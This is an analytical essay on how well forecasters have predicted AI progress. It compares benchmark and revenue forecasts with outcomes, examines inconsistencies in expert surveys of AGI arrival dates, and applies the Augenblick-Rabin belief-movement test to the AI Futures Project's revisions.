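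Forecasters did better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored forecasts that Steinhardt had published in July 2022. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, about as good as one can hope for from two questions. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters gave a narrow range for MATH that contained the result, but missed MMLU by a wide margin for the second time.

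Metaculus forecasters still seem to do worse on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all the questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The AI questions may have been harder to forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of forecasts about AI and other dangers ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered up to 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the risk of human extinction by 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accurate forecasts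 and for explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. It gives the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The 38 included four questions about AI benchmarks, counting the International Mathematical Olympiad as one. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to what actually happened:

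| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters, whose figures averaged 9.7%, were further off than the other group, whose figures averaged 24.6%. A low figure is not always a mistake. If each percentage is the chance that a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average about 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, that forecaster's figures would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand times, and 24.6% or less about once in 25.

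The four questions are far from independent, though, because the same improvements in language models raised all four results. If the questions were perfectly correlated, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters one time in ten and as badly as the experts one time in four. The truth is somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. The superforecasters probably did make a mistake, but the evidence that the experts did is much weaker.

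In his second review, in 2023, Steinhardt compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was the score they thought had a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus put that chance at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. For the experts' 95th percentile, it put the chances at 15% and 30%. The experts did better, even though their ranges were narrower, because they had placed them higher. The superforecasters' main mistake was therefore placing their ranges too low rather than making them too narrow.

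Their first forecast on the MATH question had been even worse. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, when AI had just reached 50%. Many of them apparently didn't know about that result or had run out of time to account for it.

#### Climate technology

The forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

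The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. One explanation is that specialists are generally optimistic about their own technology, and that optimism happened to be right about AI during these years. The AI experts may also have known something useful, but four related questions aren't enough to tell whether they did.

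#### Overall accuracy

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the participants' median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the assumption of no change but not the extended trend. Tetlock's political experts had also lost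 to simple rules, and so had most of the chess programmers in 1989.

The institute had hoped to use the short-term questions to learn whose long-term views deserve more trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely participants thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This is a weak test, because the participants' scores were so close that much of the ranking may be due to luck. It is not yet possible to tell from the results whether more accurate forecasters are more or less worried.

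More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Ranges that cannot all be right

Overconfidence in a forecast can sometimes be shown before the event happens. Late in 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for a range that would contain the answer with a 90% chance, rather than a best guess. One question was what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

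People's ranges for this question were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini (2025) adds in *AI forecasting retrospective* that anyone unsure could have answered "0% to 100%" and been certain to be right.

If n people give ranges, and at most k of those ranges contain any one value, then the hit rate can't be higher than k/n. Suppose ten people answer, five with ranges below 70% and five with ranges above 80%. At most five can be right, so the hit rate will be 50% or less.

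A low limit on one question doesn't prove that people are overconfident, because calibrated forecasters will occasionally disagree this much. But they would have to be right more than 90% of the time on the other questions to make up for it. Carlini gives the limit of one half only for the programming question, but he reports that people were overconfident on all of them.

The survey is unusually clear evidence about whether forecasters' ranges are too narrow. A result like Steinhardt's for MATH could mean that the range was too narrow or in the wrong place. Carlini's calculation doesn't use the outcomes of the forecasts, so a surprising year for AI can't explain what he found. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether his readers expected too much progress or too little. Carlini saw the same overconfidence in people who expect AGI soon and people who think language models will never be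 useful. However, his readers chose to take part, and other forecasters may be more careful.

### Forecasts for 2025

Not everyone who forecast AI benchmarks was too pessimistic. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about the year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Before | Median forecast | Result |
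|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
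| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The large errors were in the forecasts of revenue, which grew to nearly twice the predicted level, and of public worry about AI, which was much lower than the forecasters expected.

Some of the revenue error came from the starting figure, which was out of date. By Epoch AI's estimate, the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, not $4.7 billion. But many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

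The forecasters also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. They gave 60% to an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and only 30% for biological and similar weapons, where many doubted that AI could give much help to people without training. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

The people who took this survey were unusual. Most worked in or studied AI, usually for no more than five years, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Those who expected it by then scored slightly worse than the others, though the difference could be chance. This suggests that the group did not do well on benchmarks just because they expected fast progress and 2025 was a fast year.

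### The LEAP panel and Todd's comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Some of its forecasts have come due. The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared them with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). His figures include his own forecasts:

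| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026; most others expected less | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; the average was well below | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
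| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion in July 2026 |

In every row, progress was faster than most people expected. Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public as the most pessimistic. AI experts came closer but still underestimated the pace of progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

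Participants in the AI Digest survey correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of about 40% for the end of 2025. Most of the panel answered later, with more information, but expected a score below 32% at the end of 2026. The underestimate came from particular groups of forecasters, and more accurate forecasts were available at the time.

Todd, one of the panel members, chose which questions to discuss in an article that argues for a conclusion, so this is not a full scoring by the institute. He does report all five of his own results. Three fell inside his stated ranges, and the other two were much higher than he expected. A calibrated forecaster with 90% ranges would miss two or more out of five about 8% of the time, so his misses are better evidence that he guessed too low than that his ranges were too narrow.

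Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. At the start of 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate of the previous year or return to the older, slower one, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. He also treated gains from low scores as small. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another year and a half, but doubling gives 32%. Doubling is the better guess while scores are low, though it has to stop before 100%.

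Expert forecasts about mathematics were less accurate. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians may take years to confirm the proof, but Todd notes that AI has since solved hundreds of less famous open problems. He had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

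Most forecasters, like Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters can underestimate how quickly AI passes tests without underestimating how quickly it changes work.

On one question, superforecasters predicted an earlier date than experts or the public did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In 2025 the institute had also extended the trend in AI systems' scores in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

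AI had probably drawn level by mid-2026, inside that range, but it had not clearly pulled ahead, so the panel's question is still open. Good Judgment disputes even the tie. In *Not So Fast*, the company says that AI has not equaled its superforecasters in its own work, though it has few cases to judge from. It also cites Metaculus, whose professional forecasters have beaten AI by a large margin in every quarterly contest.

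### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could take over AI research and then surpass people. Many readers thought its pace absurdly fast. The project has since compared the scenario with events, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates that AI is progressing about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

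At that pace, an event the scenario puts 24 months after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. The scenario's dates have been too early so far, but only by a few months for events in its first two years. If the pace stayed the same, the delay would be longer for later events.

Revenue, by contrast, has been higher than forecast. In the scenario, the leading AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual revenue at around $65 billion. He calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

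The grade is limited evidence, partly because the forecasters graded their own work and had to judge how to combine many different measures into one speed. The scenario described only the course of events they thought most likely. It gave no range of dates, so the grade can't show whether they were overconfident. Their median dates were later than the scenario's, because they thought long delays more likely than equally large speedups. The grade also covers only the part of the scenario before its most dramatic claims, in which AI speeds up its own development.

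### One mistake counted many times

The recent misses are weaker evidence that forecasters expect too little from AI than their number suggests. There are dozens of them, from several groups of forecasters, and most are underestimates, but most also concern the same few companies' language models over the same few years. A new model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and computer use as well. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld closely follow those on the other three benchmarks in its survey.

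A standard formula shows how much this matters. If every pair of n questions has a correlation of r between their errors, the average error is only as informative as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the tournament's four benchmark questions are worth 1.6, and a hundred similar questions would be worth just under two. Adding more benchmarks soon stops helping. Questions about other periods or other technologies would help much more, and the tournament's forecasts about climate technology went wrong in the opposite direction.

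Todd's account of his own errors suggests that, at the start of 2025, many of the forecasts depended almost entirely on whether the faster pace of improvement would last. Suppose a forecaster gave that a 50% chance, which was reasonable at the time, and used it to forecast ten benchmarks. If the fast pace continued, all ten results would be above her median. She would seem to have made ten mistakes in the same direction, although all ten results depended on the same 50% chance.

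A forecaster who doesn't know whether AI progress will be slow or fast should give ranges that allow for both. Suppose a benchmark score would reach about 30% at the slow pace and about 60% at the fast one. If she predicts 45%, give or take eight points, she will be wrong either way. She needs a range of perhaps 25% to 65%, and a similarly wide range for every other benchmark that depends on the same pace.

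## Testing arrival dates before the event

Nobody can score a forecast of when AGI will arrive until it does, but some mistakes show earlier. If rewording a survey question changes the dates people give for the same event, those dates can't all reflect what they know. If two forecasters' ranges for the same event don't overlap, at least one range will miss. Carlini's readers, for example, gave ranges that could not all be right. And a forecaster whose probability keeps swinging up and down without getting closer to 0% or 100% is probably changing her mind too much.

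### A year or a probability

AI Impacts asks half of the researchers in its survey to name the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It gives the other half set dates, such as 20 years from now, and asks for the chance that the event will have happened by then. The survey describes human-level AI both as HLMI, which is about tasks, and as full automation of labor, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

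Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from October 2023:

| Question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| All tasks, naming a year | 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 |
| All tasks, giving a probability | 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations, naming a year | 10% chance within 40 years, 50% within 70, 90% within 100 |
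| All occupations, giving a probability | 0% chance within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The estimated chance of human-level AI by 2043, twenty years after the survey, was 50% among researchers who named a year for all tasks, 30% among those who gave a probability for all tasks, and 2% among those who gave a probability for all occupations.

The researchers who gave probabilities for all tasks had later dates and a wider spread. Their estimated chance rose from 10% to 50% over 30 years, compared with 15 years for those who named years. David Seaver found the same difference in width in his small experiment with students. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so the wider spread is probably closer to the right width, but that doesn't make the later dates more likely to be right.

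The researchers' forecasts for particular jobs changed in the same way. Half of the sample named the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople, and about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier. The other half estimated the chance by 2043. If they had shared the first group's views, most would have put it well above 50%, but their median answer was exactly 50%.

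### All tasks or all occupations

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. The researchers nevertheless put the two events decades apart. Grace and colleagues give the dates for 2022 and 2023, and Portfolio gives those for the survey of December 2024:

| Survey | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap |
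|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is shrinking but still longer than most careers. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why it is so large. The questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the one about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the one about occupations comes after several questions about particular jobs. Respondents who have just thought about surgeons and truck drivers may find it easier to imagine a job that machines can't do.

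The latest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has its own limits. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio, the authors think the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so the survey's estimate of 2042 predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

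The gap between the two dates doesn't show which is wrong. The researchers may be too optimistic about tasks, too pessimistic about occupations, or both. But readers mostly hear the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

He recommends combining the answers to the two questions. His combined forecast gives human-level AI a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original forecast for tasks alone reached 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. The range from 20% to 80% is therefore 55 years in the combined forecast, compared with 79 years for tasks alone. This narrowing is odd, because the middle dates of the two sets of answers are 69 years apart.

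This happened because Adamczewski also switched from averaging the researchers' probabilities to taking their median. Suppose three researchers put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 0%, 10% and 80%, and the chance of arrival by 2100 at 20%, 90% and 100%. From 2040 to 2100, the average rises from 30% to 70%, while the median rises from 10% to 90%. The median depends only on the middle estimate, however far away the others are, so the forecast looks more certain than the group is. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and says he has very low confidence that it is the better method.

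Even his combined range leaves out most of the disagreement. The middle half of the researchers gave human-level AI anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of arriving by 2048. Some of this spread comes from how the questions were worded, and Adamczewski notes that one could fairly call the experts' opinion undefined or unstable rather than divided.

### Whether two groups are forecasting the same event

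A single pair of 80% ranges that don't overlap is only weak evidence of overconfidence. At least one of the two ranges must be wrong, but calibrated forecasters each miss on 20% of questions, so two of them could give ranges that don't overlap on up to 40% of questions. If two groups' ranges didn't overlap on most questions, the groups could not both be calibrated.

The comparison only works if both groups are forecasting the same thing, and the best-known AI forecasts differ in what has to arrive and in what they assume:

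| Forecast | What has to arrive | Assumption | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, with limits on its cost | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
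| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

Metaculus has separate questions for weaker and stronger forms of general AI. The stronger one requires a single system to, among other things, pass a long conversation test and assemble a model car. A system without a robot could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and still fail on Metaculus. A system could also pass the Metaculus tests but be too expensive, or too weak in some professions, to meet the institute's definition. So we can't treat the difference between the two sources' dates as a disagreement about the same event.

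People who share a rough definition can still disagree about whether AI has met it. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article from the Romanian outlet Playtech, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Under that definition, 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. These researchers might not disagree with the institute's experts, who were estimating when something much more demanding would arrive.

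The institute's forecasts are also partly about what its panellists will say. It once asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed something close to a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23%. Its report at first gave this as the probability of rapid progress, but an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

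The researchers in the AI Impacts survey and the institute's experts disagree by more than the gap between their dates. HLMI includes physical tasks, so it is harder to build than the institute's AGI, yet its 50% date is eight years earlier. Removing the institute's assumption would widen the gap. However, AI Impacts asks only whether the machines would be feasible, while the institute requires a product on sale and a panel that agrees about it. Those requirements could add several years to the institute's date, which would explain some of the gap.

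The institute's experts and the AI Futures Project disagree much more. Without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' estimates imply a 20% chance (80% × 25%) that it arrives by 2039. The project gives something similar a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The project assumes no deliberate slowdown, which can explain only part of the gap. If a slowdown would rule out arrival before 2028, it would need a 43% chance of happening to bring 35% down to 20%, and a 69% chance to bring 65% down to 20%. Even then the forecasts would not match, because the experts' 20% covers eleven more years. The experts answered in April and May, before the evidence that persuaded the project in November, so some of the gap may have closed since.

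### Where the forecasters part company

Some of the disagreement about AGI starts with disagreement about much nearer events. The research organization METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours.

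At about that time, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that task length was doubling every four months. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings, or about ten months, which would put the eight-hour mark in early 2027. The experts' date of 2030 implies much slower progress or a higher barrier to reliability. This question tests the two views better than either side's claims about 2050 because people will soon know which date was closer. It wouldn't settle what happens afterwards, because the experts expect another twenty years to pass between eight-hour tasks and AGI.

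Experts on the same panel also disagree with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

The cleanest comparison of ranges comes from inside the AI Futures Project, where three authors forecast one milestone under one assumption. They call it Automated Coder: the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland and colleagues published these dates in August 2026:

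| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three 80% ranges overlap, so they pass the test. But all three can contain the actual date only if Automated Coder arrives between June 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland gives those years not much more than a 40% chance. He and Kokotajlo differ mainly in the width of their ranges. Lifland's is 13 times as wide, although their medians are only about two years apart and they work from the same model and evidence. Comparing only the medians would understate their disagreement. Kokotajlo gives a date after April 2030 a 10% chance, while Lifland gives it nearly 50%.

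### Why good forecasts move unpredictably

A forecaster who says 30% today but expects to say 40% next month should say 40% now, since she already thinks her present figure is too low. If her probabilities are sound, they will change as news arrives, but the rises and falls will balance on average.

In a good forecast, the probability of arrival by a fixed date should not change on average, but the median date can drift later. Suppose an event that hasn't happened yet has a 10% chance of happening each year. Its median date is always about six and a half years away, so each year without the event moves that date a year later. The chance that it will happen by a date five years away starts at 41%. After the first year, there is a 90% chance that this figure has dropped to 34% and a 10% chance that the event has happened, making it 100%. The weighted average is still 41%. A forecaster who has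 been saying "in twenty years" for a long time may therefore have had reasonable probabilities.

The 50% date for HLMI has moved earlier with each new AI Impacts survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the date from the 2016 survey as 2061. It was about 2060 in the 2022 survey, then 2047 and 2042 in the next two. New wording is unlikely to explain the changes, because nearly all the questions were the same in the first three rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). If the researchers could have foreseen that later respondents would name earlier dates, they should have named earlier dates themselves. But if each change is equally likely to go either way, three changes will go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. Different people also answered each time, so the series is better evidence of how the field's opinion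 has changed than of how any researcher revises a forecast.

### Measuring whether a forecaster moves too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. It needs no outcome and no opinion about what the evidence meant. It compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability.
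- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is her current probability. It is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

If a forecaster revises her beliefs correctly, how much they move should on average equal how much her uncertainty falls. She should change her mind only when she learns something, and learning should on average bring her closer to certainty.

A 2019 version of the paper uses two tosses of a fair coin as an example. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

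Suppose a forecaster's chance of AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, and up to 50% again. Each change is 0.3, which squares to 0.09, so the movement is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. Her uncertainty began at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and ended at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it rose by 0.09 instead of falling. Her excess movement is 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.36, while a good forecaster's averages zero.

The algebra shows where the excess comes from. When a probability changes from p to q, the excess movement is

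(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When a forecaster moves from probability p to probability q, the test calculates (2p − 1)(p − q). Each rise from 20% to 50% gives (−0.6) × (−0.3) = 0.18. The fall from 50% to 20% gives zero, because 2p − 1 is zero when p is 50%. The test measures whether a forecaster tends to move back towards 50% after leaving it. If her beliefs were sound, the average of q would equal p for every value of p, and the expression would average zero.

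### Why one series proves little

A good forecaster could still produce this series by bad luck. Starting at 20%, her probability can rise to 50% at most 40% of the time, because more frequent rises would bring the average of her later forecasts above 20%. From 50%, it can fall to 20% at most 62.5% of the time, for a similar reason. The whole series has a probability of at most 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.4 = 10%. That is unusual but not strong evidence of a fault, since several good forecasters in a hundred might produce such a series.

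Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement would justify a stronger conclusion. For someone who starts at 50%, average movement should be 0.25, so movement above 5 can happen at most 5% of the time. They lowered that limit to 2.69 with a more careful argument, and their simulations suggest that the true figure is about 1.31. Exceeding even 1.31 would take fifteen swings of 30 percentage points. A single series also can't show that someone has moved too little, because there may have been no news.

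The test becomes useful when researchers average the excess movement over many series, as *Belief Movement* and *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) both do. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 world events. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do the same on others, so this seems to be a stable habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

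Excess movement is not the same as overconfidence. Augenblick and Rabin worked out what four common mistakes do in a simple model, compared with weighing the evidence correctly:

| Mistake | Movement | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Making too much of new evidence | Too much | Too much |
| Making too little of new evidence | Too little | Too little |
| Giving earlier beliefs too little weight | Too much | Too little |
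| Giving earlier beliefs far too much weight | Too little | Too much |

Two of the four make people overconfident, but one increases how much their forecasts move and the other reduces it. A forecaster who has named the same year for AGI for a decade would show no excess movement, even though she might be the most overconfident of all.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project's updates concern several milestones, so combining them into one series would show changes that no forecaster made. Journalists often describe the project's dates as moving back and forth. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and late that year he said it was around 2030. In 2026 the project's dates moved earlier again.

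Automated Coder has the clearest record. The dates for early 2026 and April come from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone, reached when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the authors expected it in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is the milestone closest to most definitions of AGI. In April, the authors' medians for it moved about a year and a half earlier, and in November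 they gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

These medians aren't enough on their own for the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin show that no series of expected values, however much they change, can by itself prove that someone is revising badly, because the size of the changes can't be judged without knowing how uncertain the person was. The same is true of median dates. A two-year change is large for Kokotajlo, whose range for Automated Coder covers about three years, and trivial for Lifland, whose range covers more than forty.

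The test requires the probability of arrival by one fixed date from each update. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability for AGI by the end of 2028 went from 50% in April 2025 to 30% late that year and 60% in November 2026. Only the 50% follows from his published median, and the other two figures are for illustration. The movement would be 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 and his uncertainty would have fallen by 0.01, leaving an excess of 0.12, which is far too little to count against him.

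The test also provides no information about Kokotajlo's latest revision for Superhuman AI Researcher, because he started at 50%. Any change from 50% has an excess of zero, whether it ends at 51% or 99%.

Kokotajlo's reasons for a revision are more informative. He and his colleagues moved their dates in April partly because METR had measured new models and revised its method. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also cut his estimate of the task length required for Automated Coder, from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. It could be right, but it rests on his impression of one model, and someone less impressed could have kept it at three years.

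### Applying the test to Metaculus

Metaculus suits the test better in one way, because its users enter a whole distribution of dates. Anyone can see each day's estimate of the chance of arrival by, say, 2035 and calculate its movement. But this would still be a single series, because the chances of arrival by 2034, 2035 and 2036 rise and fall together, so using all three adds almost nothing.

The average forecast can also change because different people are forecasting. If half the users say 20% and half say 60%, the average is 40%. If more of the second group visit the site after a new model comes out, the average rises even though nobody has changed their mind. To separate changes of mind from changes in who is forecasting, a researcher would have to follow the same users over time, preferably across many AI questions with different answers.

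### When a large revision is right

The AI Futures Project defends its latest revision by saying that it had received a great deal of evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. They estimated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, whose overall pace they had judged too fast in August.

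Good forecasters should change their forecasts a lot when they receive strong evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, and a forthcoming report has a one-in-eight chance of raising this to 90% and will otherwise lower it to 10%. The average forecast after the report is still 20%. The jump to 90% has an excess movement of 0.42, which looks like overreaction, while each fall to 10% has an excess of −0.06. Since seven falls are expected for every jump, the excess averages to zero. People who notice only the jumps will think that forecasters overreact.

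*Overinference from Weak Signals* also suggests that people usually overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If METR's estimate is as strong as the project believes, the more common mistake would be to revise a forecast too little in response.

The estimate also showed a mistake in the project's earlier forecasts. In an August update, less than three months before, Kokotajlo's version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, and the other authors' versions had given even less. Yet in the same update the authors wrote that they felt somewhat more confident, partly because their modeling had improved. They were also encouraged that three ways of estimating the date of Automated Coder, based on task length, coding speed and revenue, had given similar answers. One miss at 4% can be bad luck, but it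 suggests that the agreement among the methods was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The November forecast also relies on several methods that agree, dating Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. But several of them use Anthropic's figures about its own work or staff estimates of how much AI helps them. The earliest date comes from accepting METR's estimate and keeping only the runs of the project's model that match it. If those figures are too high, most of the methods will give dates that are too early.

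METR's range includes a pace 1.3 times the historical one. At that pace, the same calculation gives an acceleration from AI of about 1.2, which would be much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly, might have made modeling errors, and had not determined why their earlier model was wrong.

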